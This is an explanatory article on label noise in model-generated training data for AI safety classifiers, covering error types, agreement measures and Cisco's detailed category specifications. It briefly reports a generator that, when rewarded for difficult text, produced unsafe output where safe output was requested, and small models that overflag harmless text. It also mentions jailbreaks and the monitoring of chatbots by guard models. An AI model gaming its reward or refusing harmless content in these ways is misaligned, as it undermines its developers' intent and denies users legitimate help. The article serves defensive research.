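# Label noise in weakly labelled and synthetic training data for safety classifiers, and how it is found and measured

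## Safety classifiers, weak labels and label noise

A safety classifier, also called a guard model or guardrail, is a model that classifies text or images by whether they break a content rule. It usually works alongside a chatbot or an agent (a language model that can use tools and act on a computer). It checks the user's prompt before the main model answers, or the reply before the user sees it, and the surrounding software then lets the item through, blocks it or passes it to a person. The hard cases are close to the edge of the rule. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on its own classifiers, gives the example of an arsonist and a fire investigator, who may both ask about accelerants and ignition points.

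A safety classifier learns the boundary between categories such as "harmful" and "harmless" from labelled training examples. Some of the labels are wrong. Label noise is the share of labels that differ from those the written rule would give if applied correctly.

Language models now write most of these examples, label them, or do both, so nobody has checked most of the labels. Llama Guard, the 2023 model that set the pattern for open guard models, was trained on collected and annotated text, whereas HaloGuard was trained on 1.26 million records that a model generated from written rules. GPT models also generated 85% of the training set for WildGuard, a 2024 dataset and classifier, according to *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea, 2025), although the HaloGuard report lists WildGuard as collected and annotated.

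### Why models took over the work

The most obvious reason to use weak labels is cost. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) had professional reviewers and six models label the same 1,500 videos for an advertising company, marking drugs, violence and children's content. The reviewers' labels cost $974 and scored 0.98 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The models' labels cost between $25 and $459 and scored between 0.86 and 0.91. One of the two best models cost $28, so a developer could already buy labels for about a thirtieth of the price by accepting more errors. Those models are old by now, so the gap in quality has probably narrowed.

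Real harmful examples are also rare. If one message in a thousand broke a rule, a team would have to read ten million messages to collect ten thousand violations. A generator can produce violations on request, including kinds of attack that no user has tried yet.

Moderation also affects the people who do it. Moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, and the material includes violence and sexual abuse. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, note that moderators report anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress from this work.

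### From written rule to trained classifier

A weak label comes from a rule, a model or the way an example was produced, rather than from a person judging the example. Weak labels enter a training set at several stages of its construction, as do other kinds of error. Few developers take every step described below. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a report from Ant Group's AI Security Lab on a classifier that detects attacks against agents, documents most of them, with models doing the labelling at each stage.

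1. Developers write the category definition, the text that says what counts as a violation. Ant Group's covers 185 variants of risk; HaloGuard's has 2,940 subcategories. A vague definition adds errors that every later step inherits, because labellers and checkers all work from the same unclear text.

2. A language model generates examples. Ant Group's team gave each definition to 74 open models and asked for pairs, a risky text and a harmless one that resembles it. This step adds examples that do not match the request. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, saw an extreme case at Apple: they rewarded a generator for text that their classifier found difficult, and it began to produce unsafe text where they had asked for safe text, and the reverse.

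3. Each example gets a label. The cheapest method keeps the instruction as the label, so that whatever came back from a request for a harmful prompt counts as harmful. The alternative is to ask another model. Labelling adds the generator's misses in one case and the labelling model's own blind spots in the other, which is why Ilin and colleagues treat all initial labels of generated data as weak.

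4. Developers augment the set, which means multiplying it by paraphrase or translation. Ant Group's team translated its English examples into Chinese and spread further copies over 131 other languages. Augmentation adds copies whose meaning has drifted while the label stayed put. When Dinută and colleagues translated prompts into another language and back, some came out completely changed, with Russian a particular offender.

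5. They merge the result with existing datasets. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), a project that assembled about 200,000 training examples, the researchers mapped each source's annotations onto one set of categories. Merging adds errors of translation between rules, since a text that one dataset counts as toxic may be acceptable under another's definition.

6. A verification pass gives each example and its label a second judgement before training. Ant Group's pipeline drops any example on which the generator's intended label and a labelling model's answer disagree, then has a larger model relabel the remainder and drops further disagreements. That left 935,405 user queries. Verification removes errors on which the two judgements differ and leaves those that they share. Researchers who train on synthetic data alone lean on this step heavily: *BARRED* (2026), which has models debate each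 example, starts from the premise that model-written labels are often noisy.

7. Some systems store verdicts, saving a judgement and reusing it whenever the same or a similar item turns up. A stored verdict adds no new kind of error, but it copies an existing one onto every match.

8. In a human audit, people relabel a sample so that they can estimate the error rate of the whole. An audit measures errors that all the models share, though it corrects only those in the sample.

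9. The developers train the classifier. Training can smooth over scattered mistakes, and it can also turn a recurring mistake into the classifier's own rule.

Ant Group built its test sets without the eighth step. Seven models vote on each test example, and four must agree. This filter is stricter than the one for the training set, but two of the seven models also labelled and verified the training data. A mistake shared by most of the voters would raise the classifier's score instead of lowering it.

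### Counting errors

Suppose 10,000 messages reach a classifier and 100 of them are truly harmful.

| | Flagged as harmful | Passed as harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Truly harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The 198 harmless messages that the classifier flagged are false positives, and the 10 harmful ones that it passed are false negatives. Recall is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, here 90 of 288, or 31%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.46. The base rate is the share of all items that are truly harmful, here 1%.

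Precision depends heavily on the base rate. On a test set that is half harmful, the same classifier, still catching 90% of harmful messages and flagging 2% of harmless ones, has a precision of 98%. About 46% of the examples in Ant Group's query test set are harmful. Balanced sets like this are convenient for comparing classifiers, but precision measured on them is a poor guide to how many false alarms a deployed classifier will raise.

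The same table can describe a labeller. If the columns were labels instead of a classifier's decisions, 208 of the 10,000 labels would be wrong, a label noise of 2.1%. Although that rate is low, 69% of the items labelled "harmful" would be harmless, so a classifier trained on these labels would be given mostly wrong examples of harm.

### Weak supervision before language models

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing any correct answers, a method that *REALM* (2026), a paper on training from noisy annotations, calls seminal. The method starts with a guess at the true labels and uses it to estimate how often each annotator confuses one label with another. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, giving reliable annotators more weight, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In 2016 Alexander Ratner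 and colleagues at Stanford applied the idea to labels produced by software, an approach they called data programming. Instead of labelling examples, an expert writes short labelling functions, such as "vote spam if the message contains this phrase", and a statistical model estimates each function's accuracy from how the votes agree and conflict. Their system Snorkel, published in 2017, made the approach practical and helped to establish the term weak supervision. In their basic form, these methods assume that labellers err independently given the true label. If two labellers make the same mistakes, their agreement looks like evidence of accuracy, and this problem has grown now that the labellers are language models with similar training.

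### Random flips and recurring mistakes

Two training sets with the same share of wrong labels can produce very different classifiers, depending on whether the errors are spread across all kinds of examples or concentrated in one kind.

Start with the random case, in which each label flips with the same probability r, below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, surveys the theory, which goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988. Let e be a classifier's true error rate. It disagrees with a noisy label in two situations: it is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability (1 − r)e, or it is right and the label has flipped, with probability r(1 − e). The sum is

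r + (1 − 2r)e.

If every label has the same probability r of being flipped, and r is below one half, a classifier with true error e has an apparent error of r + (1 − 2r)e. Differences between classifiers shrink by the factor 1 − 2r, but their order does not change, so the best classifier on clean labels is still the best on noisy ones, given enough examples to detect the difference. The decision boundary does not move either, because a text that is harmful with probability p gets the label "harmful" with probability r + (1 − 2r)p, which exceeds one half exactly when p does.

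In the bound that Diochnos derives, the number of examples needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows with 1/(1 − 2r)², where r is the rate at which labels are flipped. Compared with clean labels, a flip rate of 10% multiplies that number by about 1.6, 20% by about 2.8 and 40% by 25. The proof assumes that one of the candidate classifiers follows the true rule exactly and that training finds the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels. Neither condition is guaranteed for neural networks, so these figures are more a rough guide to how data needs grow with label noise than a forecast.

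Random flips are a stronger assumption than the theory needs. The survey covers noise whose rate varies because some texts are harder to label than others, provided the rate stays below one half for every text. It also covers an adversary who can choose whether to corrupt each label in a randomly selected subset. The method of fewest disagreements needs no more examples against this adversary than under random flips. In both settings, the right label remains more likely than the wrong one for every text. The theory's guarantee no longer holds once some recognisable kind of text gets the wrong label more than half the time.

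An invented training set of 10,000 examples illustrates the difference. Of these, 1,000 are harmless questions from people defending computer systems, such as "how does this phishing kit work, so that I can block it?" One candidate classifier follows the written rule on every example. The other wrongly flags all the defenders' questions but otherwise follows the rule, so its true error rate is 10%. The table shows how many training labels each classifier contradicts.

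| Training labels | Classifier that follows the rule | Classifier that flags defenders |
|---|---:|---:|
| All correct | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% flipped at random (expected) | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Every defender's question labelled harmful | 1,000 | 0 |

Both noisy sets contain about 1,000 wrong labels. When the errors are random flips, the right classifier still matches more labels than the wrong one, but its lead shrinks from 1,000 to 800, a factor of 1 − 2r where the flip rate r is 0.1. When the labeller makes the same mistake on every defender's question, the wrong classifier matches every label.

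More data reduces the effect of random flips but not of the recurring mistake. If the rate of random flips rises to 30% and the set holds only ten defenders' questions, there is a 15% chance that at least half of them are mislabelled, in which case the wrong classifier would match the labels on these questions at least as well as the right one. With a hundred such questions, the chance falls below one in ten thousand. With the recurring mistake, all such questions are labelled "harmful" however many there are, so each one added makes the wrong rule look better supported.

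Cleaning by training loss has the same limit. Ilin and colleagues trained a classifier, dropped the examples that it still fitted badly, and trained again. F1 rose on all four of their benchmarks, including from 0.49 to 0.59 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations. The method finds labels that clash with the prevailing pattern in the data. If every example of a kind is mislabelled in the same way, the classifier learns the mistake and fits those examples well, so the filter is unlikely to remove them.

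### What experiments have found

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, corrupted labels on purpose to compare random errors with errors between easily confused options. They trained a model at Intel to sort messages, for example by choosing the department that should handle a support ticket, using 2,818 examples written by a language model. Flipping 10% of the labels at random caused no detectable change in accuracy, and flipping 20% lowered it by 3.4 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when they instead changed 20% of the labels to the option that the model already tended to confuse with the right one. For a simple word-counting classifier, changing 40% of the labels lowered accuracy by 19.5 points when the changes were random and by 35.1 points when they were to confusable options.

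Each result for the main model comes from a single run, and the researchers chose the confusable options by looking at the test items, which may exaggerate the gap. The numbers also don't carry over directly to safety classifiers. In a task with twelve options, random flips spread the wrong labels over eleven options, while confusable flips concentrate them on one. A classifier that chooses between harmful and harmless has only one wrong option, so the two kinds of noise can differ only in which examples are mislabelled.

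*Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) gives more direct evidence that trained models pick up their labeller's mistakes. It trained a model to find names in text, using labels from a language model, and then compared the two on fresh text. The language model had also made an error on 79% of the names that the trained model missed, and on 55% of those that it found but put in the wrong category. Some overlap would exist anyway, because some names are hard for any model, but the difference between the two figures suggests that omissions pass from labeller to trained model more readily than wrong categories do.

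The comparison closest to safety work is in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* by Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026). They built TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 model-written answers to questions about supplied documents. A detector has to decide whether an answer contradicts the documents or adds claims that they do not support. Up to six people labelled each sentence in the first round, and the team used Dawid and Skene's method to find and remove the weakest annotators. The team then made four noisy versions of the labels. One flips labels at random, two substitute the votes of annotators who disagreed with the final label, and one uses the verdicts of a language model judge. The paper gives the noise level as 15% for all four, but the judge matched the human labels only 74.9% of the time, so the version with its verdicts may well be noisier.

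A detector fine-tuned on clean labels reached an F1 of 0.663. Random flips lowered it to 0.631, and the three realistic kinds of noise lowered it to between 0.632 and 0.643. The paper's introduction lists as a finding that realistic noise, as opposed to random noise, harms the detector, but its results section reports no significant difference, and the F1 scores support the results section. Accuracy fell only with realistic noise, as the theory predicts. It was 0.727 with clean labels, 0.732 with random flips, and 0.684 to 0.701 with realistic noise, but these differences are too small to rely on.

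TRIVIA+ is therefore weak support at best for the claim that realistic noise does more damage. The judge's labels, which were the most likely to repeat one mistake, reduced F1 the least. Annotator disagreement may be a mild form of realistic noise, because people disagree about many kinds of hard answers and nothing in the design causes one recognisable kind to be mislabelled most of the time. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work on text classification in which BERT, an older language model, was robust to random label flips but was harmed by weak labellers' errors.

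The effect on testing was much larger. Chen and colleagues tested a detector made from a language model with three worked examples in its prompt. Its F1 was 0.692 against the human labels but rose to 0.929 against the judge's labels, because the detector and the judge made many of the same mistakes. Random flips in the test labels lowered the measured score to 0.613.

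## Short and long category definitions compared at Cisco

If a category definition does not settle a case, labellers have to rely on habit, and two careful labellers can give the same text different labels without either misreading anything. A language model fills the gap from its training and tends to fill it the same way each time, so a vague definition can cause recurring errors rather than random ones.

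Most published safety taxonomies define each category in a sentence or two. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) tested whether much longer definitions give more consistent labels. Berlin and Swanda work at Cisco AI Defense, which sells software for screening conversations with AI systems. They wrote a specification for each category, which they call a constitution, and the one for harassment runs to more than 300 lines. Rules this detailed are hard to write, and OpenAI, which has released ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, noted that even experienced teams struggle to turn general safety goals into precise rules.

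### One request under two definitions

A user might ask a chatbot for an angry post that calls a named senator's response to a flood lazy and incompetent. Cisco's one-paragraph definition of harassment covers anything that enables or promotes "harassment, intimidation, or targeted abuse", and its examples include bullying, emotional abuse and hostility unrelated to protected characteristics such as race. The post would be hostile and would target one person, so a labeller could reasonably flag it. Another could pass it as ordinary political criticism, which the paragraph does not mention. OpenAI's published definition does not settle the question either, because it defines harassment as content that promotes "harassing language towards any target".

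Cisco previously defined harassment in three places: a public description, a workbook of rulings for its human reviewers and a classification prompt embedded in code. They differed on whether criticism of a public figure's professional performance counted as harassment. Berlin and Swanda merged the three into one specification and wrote down a ruling wherever the sources conflicted.

Under the specification, a labeller applies three tests in order and flags content only if it passes all three. The target must be real, which excludes abuse of an AI or a hypothetical person. The intent must be hostile and personal, which excludes criticism and debate. The behaviour must be sustained, coordinated or threatening. The senator is a real target, but the post criticises how the senator did the job, so it fails the second test and gets a negative label.

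A long definition can be precise and still classify requests in a way few people would want. The first version of the specification excluded political criticism, and under it the labelling model passed 17 requests to fabricate defamatory claims about named politicians. All four of Cisco's annotators had labelled most of these requests as harassment.

### The parts of a specification

Every specification has the same ten parts. It starts with an identifying header and a short definition, followed by the required elements, each with its inclusions and exclusions. Other parts set the unit of judgement (the whole conversation, since an attack can build up over several turns), list behaviours such as stalking, and define the borders with neighbouring categories. Worked examples and past edge cases come last, and the team adds an edge case each time it settles a dispute. One part sets how readily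 to flag when in doubt. For harassment this is "high conservatism", which means flagging only when every required element is unambiguously present.

The remaining part separates two labels. Intent records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and content records whether harmful material appeared in the conversation. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, intent is positive and content is negative. If a user innocently asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse of a real person, intent is negative and content is positive. A company needs the intent label to find repeat abusers, but the content label is enough if it only wants to stop harmful text from being shown. With a single label, two labellers who agreed about what happened could still give different answers, because one was judging the user and the other the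 text.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) provides a precedent. The model classifies text under whatever policy a developer supplies, and the guide's sample spam policy has one label for spam that appears in the text and another for a request to write spam. The guide's advice on length differs greatly from Cisco's practice. Based on early testing, it recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens, less than a page, although the model can give reasonable results with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Berlin and Swanda included the smaller version of this model in their experiment. With the full specification, it agreed with the leading models about as well as they agreed with each other on most comparisons.

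### The experiment

The study covered harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. It compared six sources of definitions: OpenAI's moderation service, Meta's Llama Guard 3, the AILuminate benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, NVIDIA's AEGIS, Cisco's paragraph and Cisco's specification. Six models did the labelling: four from OpenAI (GPT-5.4, its smaller versions Mini and Nano, and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

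Berlin and Swanda took 392 of the conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Four human annotators labelled all of these using the full specifications. The other conversations came from WildChat, a collection of about a million real exchanges with ChatGPT. For each category, the researchers took 200 conversations that Cisco's existing pipeline had flagged as possible violations and 1,000 that were probably harmless, then reweighted the results to match ordinary traffic. They had used neither dataset to refine the specifications.

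*HarmBench* sorts its test requests into seven categories, such as "Illegal Activities" and "General Harm", but does not define them. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built it to test whether attacks can make a model misbehave. They had GPT-4 summarise four companies' usage policies, and wrote requests by hand that most reasonable people would not want a public model to fulfil. The missing definitions did little damage to that test, which checks whether a model complies with each request. But other people now treat the category names as labels. Berlin and Swanda point out that two open-source testing tools, Promptfoo and garak, include HarmBench material, so a developer who tests a guard model with them relies on these undefined categories.

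### Where the labels differed

Berlin and Swanda first had GPT-5.4 label HarmBench under each definition and compared the results with each other and with the human labels. For hate speech, any two sets of labels disagreed on only 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000, probably because most definitions state the central requirement, an attack on people for a protected characteristic, in one sentence. For non-violent crime, they disagreed on 209 to 587 per 1,000, compared with the 500 expected if both sets were assigned by coin toss.

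Copyright probably explains part of this. A quarter of HarmBench's 400 text requests ask for copyrighted material, but none of the five short definitions of non-violent crime mentions copyright, so anyone applying them has to decide whether copying a song counts. If the model counted it under one definition but not under another, the copyright requests alone would add about 250 disagreements per 1,000.

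The researchers then compared three of the annotators with three models (GPT-5.4, Opus and Gemini), all using the specification. The table shows, for each group, how many conversations per 1,000 did not get the same intent label from all three members.

| Category | Three people | Three models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 43.4 | 37.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 301.0 | 84.2 |
| Hate speech | 23.0 | 13.5 |

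The difference for harassment is about two of the 392 conversations. For non-violent crime it is large, and Berlin and Swanda attribute it to people falling back on intuition because they cannot keep hundreds of lines of rules in mind. But much of the gap may come from disagreement over whether piracy counts as non-violent crime. One annotator in four flagged a request to download a copyrighted film for free, and Berlin and Swanda count 100 similar cases. The specification explicitly covers piracy, so the three who did not flag the request were wrong by the written rule. The human panel split on 118 conversations in total. If the person who flagged piracy was on the panel, most of those splits could come from one rule that the other annotators overlooked or found implausible. That would be a serious labelling error, but a reminder about piracy might have fixed it.

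The annotators' way of working may also have put them at a disadvantage. Berlin and Swanda examined the 91 cases in which most of the people disagreed with most of the models. They found that annotators often filed a conversation under one neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without considering whether it also belonged under non-violent crime. The models judged one category per call, and people might have made fewer of these mistakes if they had answered one yes-or-no question at a time. The annotators also flagged things that merely sounded harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable victim.

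The main result comes from WildChat, where each model labelled every conversation once with Cisco's paragraph and once with the specification. The table gives the number of disagreements with Opus on intent per 1,000 conversations under each definition.

| Category | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harassment | 11.5 → 0.7 | 22.9 → 0.4 | 40.4 → 5.9 |
| Non-violent crime | 6.2 → 1.4 | 7.2 → 2.8 | 19.2 → 5.1 |
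| Hate speech | 1.5 → 0.4 | 2.9 → 0.6 | 5.6 → 2.2 |

The fall in disagreement from 22.9 to 0.4 is the source of the "up to 57 times" figure in the paper's abstract. It is the largest reduction in 30 comparisons (five models against Opus, three categories, two labels). Disagreement fell in all 30, with a median reduction of about fivefold.

The harassment figure of 0.4 also rests on very few disagreements. Because of the reweighting, a single disagreement among the 1,000 probably harmless conversations would add 0.99 to the figure, whereas one among the 200 suspected violations adds only 0.044. The figure therefore reflects about nine disagreements among the suspected violations and none among the probably harmless ones. Finding none in 1,000 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per 1,000, and at that rate the improvement would be roughly sevenfold. The paper's margin of error,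 plus or minus 0.3, does not include this uncertainty because it comes from resampling the same conversations, which cannot produce a disagreement in a group that had none.

GPT-5.4 Nano also improved but remained much less consistent than the larger models. In 93% of its disagreements with Opus, Nano flagged the text and Opus did not. Nano matched harmful keywords without applying the exclusions that followed them, so it treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. Newer small models may do better, but anyone who uses a model like this to label training data cheaply will get wrong labels concentrated on recognisable kinds of harmless text.

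### Using disagreement to find gaps

When models disagree, Berlin and Swanda treat the disagreement as a sign that the specification is unclear, instead of settling it by majority vote. They then use the disagreement to find the unclear sentence.

1. Models from different companies label a sample of 200 to 300 conversations per category. Models from one company may share biases, so their agreement says less about the text.
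2. An AI agent traces each disagreement to a section of the specification, works out what is ambiguous and drafts an edit.
3. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit.
4. The models label the same sample again, to check that the edit resolved the disagreement without causing new ones.

One edit to the harassment specification established that the content label is negative when a user quotes a threat in order to report it. Another made the intent label positive when a user supplies a threat and asks the model to polish it. Most of the suggested edits were sound, but some conflicted with earlier rulings or other sections, and the reviewer had to correct or discard those.

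*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) independently supports this reading of disagreement. The study repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 13 models and three doctoral students. The models disagreed mostly on the texts that also divided the students. When the researchers clarified a vague set of instructions, agreement rose both among the people and between people and models.

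Having a person approve a model's edits may not add much. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of revising labelling rules for transcripts of tutoring sessions, using cases on which six models disagreed. The models' combined labels matched the experts' labels 53.4% of the time with the original rules, and 53.7% after experts reviewed and edited a model's proposed revisions. Agreement rose to 64.9% when the experts instead labelled disputed cases themselves and explained their reasons, and a model rewrote the rules from those explanations. Agreement was 57.8% with rules that the same experts had spent six months refining by hand.

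The comparison is not entirely fair, because each expert spent about 53 minutes reviewing edits and 169 explaining labels, and did the explaining last, with more practice. But the difference is plausible, because a model drafting an edit has to guess where the experts want the boundary, and a reviewer may approve a sensible-looking sentence that puts it in the wrong place. Cisco's process falls between the two methods. Its reviewers mostly judge drafts, but they can also make a ruling themselves, such as "this should not be flagged, it is professional criticism", and have the AI write it into the text.

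Even after refinement, the three leading models disagreed 191 times on WildChat, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda checked a random sample by hand and found that most were ambiguous. In these cases, each model cited a real but different provision of the specification. More than 30 of the disagreements involved role-play personas directed at real people, and more than 20 involved a conflict between a rule about slurs and an exception for education. In one conversation, a user asked how to build a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on their own machines "for learning", and how to make it undetectable. Opus treated the request as educational, while the other five models flagged it.

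In such cases, the labellers disagree because some are more suspicious of the user before they start reading. The conservatism setting was meant to fix this, but two models given the same word, "high" or "moderate", applied it differently. Berlin and Swanda leave open how to word the setting so that different labellers start out equally suspicious.

### Did the labels become more accurate?

The WildChat results measure only agreement, and labellers can agree on a wrong answer. An instruction never to flag anything would reduce disagreement to zero. The refinement process has the same weakness because it finds only the gaps that models fill differently, so nobody reviews a sentence that all the models misread in the same way.

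Models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If that still holds, disagreement between models will become a weaker test of a specification as models improve.

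Raw disagreement also falls when a category gets narrower, whether or not the labellers understand it better. Berlin and Swanda mention that as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under the specification. Suppose these were WildChat conversations and all came from the suspected violations. Two models that each flagged 16 conversations, with none in common, would disagree on 32. After reweighting, that is 1.4 per 1,000, which is 16 times lower than the 22.9 under the paragraph, even though the models would have agreed on no cases of harassment.

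Krippendorff's alpha, which Nakamura and colleagues used for their human coders, corrects for this. It compares the observed disagreement with the amount that the overall mix of labels would produce by chance. If two models each flag a share p of conversations, chance disagreement is 2p(1 − p), and

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / 2p(1 − p).

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for models that flag at random. Berlin and Swanda do not report how often the models flagged harassment using the paragraph definition, so the table covers three possible rates. All figures except alpha are per 1,000 conversations.

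| Definition | Flagged by each model | Observed disagreement | Chance disagreement | Alpha |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Specification | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.72 |
| Paragraph, if models flag 15 | 15 | 22.9 | 29.6 | 0.23 |
| Paragraph, if models flag 30 | 30 | 22.9 | 58.2 | 0.61 |
| Paragraph, if models flag 45 | 45 | 22.9 | 86.0 | 0.73 |

If the flag rate was 15 per 1,000, the specification improved agreement a great deal, but if it was 45, the specification only narrowed the category. Cisco's pipeline suspected harassment in only 8.8 conversations per 1,000, so 45 would be a high rate, and the specification probably brought some real improvement. Still, a rise in alpha from somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6 to about 0.7 is a much more modest result than a 57-fold reduction.

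Publishing alpha and the flag rate for each definition would settle the question, although alpha would have a wide margin of error with so few positives. The choice of measure matters because Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected measure that researchers use for moderation, stays close to raw agreement for very rare categories. It would be 0.999 for the two models with no flag in common.

The study's only direct measure of accuracy is the F1 of the harassment specification on HarmBench, which rose from 0.47 in the first version to 0.65 in version 1.5. The error rates in the paper imply that the annotators had labelled about 40 conversations as harassment. The first version caught 14 of them and version 1.5 caught 21, so the later version still missed nearly half. False alarms fell from about six to four. The study gives no matching F1 for the one-paragraph definition, so the score compares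 only the two long definitions.

The score also depends on treating the human labels as correct, although Berlin and Swanda argue elsewhere in the paper that their annotators strayed from the written rules. A higher F1 may partly mean that the specification moved towards the annotators' intuitions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly argues that published labels in research data may follow conventions missing from the written instructions. Independent coders who applied one published set of instructions, for spotting politicians who claim credit, reached an alpha of only about 0.43.

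Better evidence that detail improves accuracy comes from outside Cisco. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky by hand, then gave models increasingly detailed versions of the network's policy. With only short label descriptions, the models flagged far more posts than the human labellers did. Adding detailed rules roughly halved the flagging and raised F1 by up to 25%. With the full policy, the best model still reached an F1 of only 0.60 on randomly chosen posts. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) tested an automatic method for drafting policies and found smaller gains, with average F1 rising from 0.752 to 0.792 for one small model. The gains were largest for violence, harassment and self-harm, and almost zero for sexual content, where a short definition already worked well.

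Majumdar and colleagues also found reason to doubt that a model uses every rule in a long specification. They asked two models to quote the rules behind their decisions on posts that Bluesky had moderated, and each left about half of the policy's 177 rules uncited. Some of those rules probably never applied, and a model's quotations may not show what determined its answer.

A definition is also hard to replace once a classifier has learned it, so mistakes in the definition are much easier to fix before training than afterwards. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on its own categories, scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random Bluesky posts. Giving it Bluesky's policy raised the score to 0.24, but the general model Meta built Llama Guard 4 from scored 0.44 with the same policy.

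Berlin and Swanda withheld the specifications because they describe harmful behaviour in detail and include adversarial examples, so nobody outside Cisco can fully check the result. Others can copy the format, but they cannot check whether a particular label follows from the text. Cisco, which employs the researchers, also has a commercial interest in the finding because it is moving its product's entire safety taxonomy to this method.

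### Whether disagreement should be removed

Cisco's method assumes that labellers should agree. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that whether they should depends on what the data is for. In descriptive annotation, people give their own opinions, and the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one written view, which a company needs if it wants a classifier to enforce its policy. Label noise, in the sense of labels that depart from a rule, exists only in prescriptive data. The researchers' main complaint is that many datasets are neither, because their creators gave annotators a brief definition and left them to fill in the rest.

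They tested this by asking 60 people to label 200 tweets as hateful or not. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these tweets. One group gave personal opinions, another applied a short definition, and a third followed detailed guidelines. Agreement, measured by a chance-corrected score called Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20 for personal opinions, 0.15 for the short definition and 0.78 for the detailed guidelines, so the short definition was no better than none. The result supports Cisco's case for detail, but it also shows that people can follow detailed rules, at least for one category and 200 short texts. Cisco's annotators had to apply several very long documents, so both findings may be right.

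Some researchers argue for keeping disagreement between annotators because it carries information. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that the idea of a single correct answer for every item is a myth, and that differences between annotators can reveal a range of reasonable interpretations. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, distinguishes this variation from errors such as lapses of attention, and urges researchers to publish every annotator's label instead of only the majority's. Safety data also raises a question of fairness. Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that annotators who are not Black are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A majority vote can hide that pattern, and a written rule can make it official if the people affected had no part in writing the rule.

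Berlin and Swanda reply that their specifications are prescriptive, and detailed enough that any remaining disagreement reveals a gap in the text rather than a legitimate difference between labellers. Cisco adds that people cannot debate each case when software flags thousands of conversations an hour, and that customers want the same case to get the same answer every month. This is convincing for the decision to block, which has to go one way or the other, but less so as an account of the 191 leftover disagreements, most of which were about how much benefit of the doubt to give a user. Majumdar and colleagues found something similar on Bluesky. When two of them judged which of two disagreeing models had made the better decision, their agreement was only 0.27 on Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected score. A further ruling would make the labels in such cases consistent by choosing a side.

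*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a statistical way to examine this question. Its framework separates item difficulty from annotator bias and momentary slips, and tests whether one shared truth or several individual ones describe a task better. In the meantime, a team can enforce one written rule and still keep the individual votes, or give disputed cases a third label, as some developers of guard models do.

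One of Cisco's cases shows why individual annotators' votes are worth keeping. When four annotators labelled a request for a persuasive article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated, only one flagged it as hate speech. A majority vote would have discarded the only label that showed the specification had no rule on genocide denial.

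## Labels taken from the generating instruction in Constitutional Classifiers

Cisco's labellers apply a rule to an existing conversation. Developers can instead start with the rule, use it to instruct a model to write text, and keep the instruction as the label. The label then describes what the developers asked for, which may differ from what the model wrote.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built this way to defend its Claude models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. The system targets information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the reply as Claude writes it. The paper leaves out some details for security reasons, so Anthropic may have run checks that it did not report.

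### From a list of topics to a classifier

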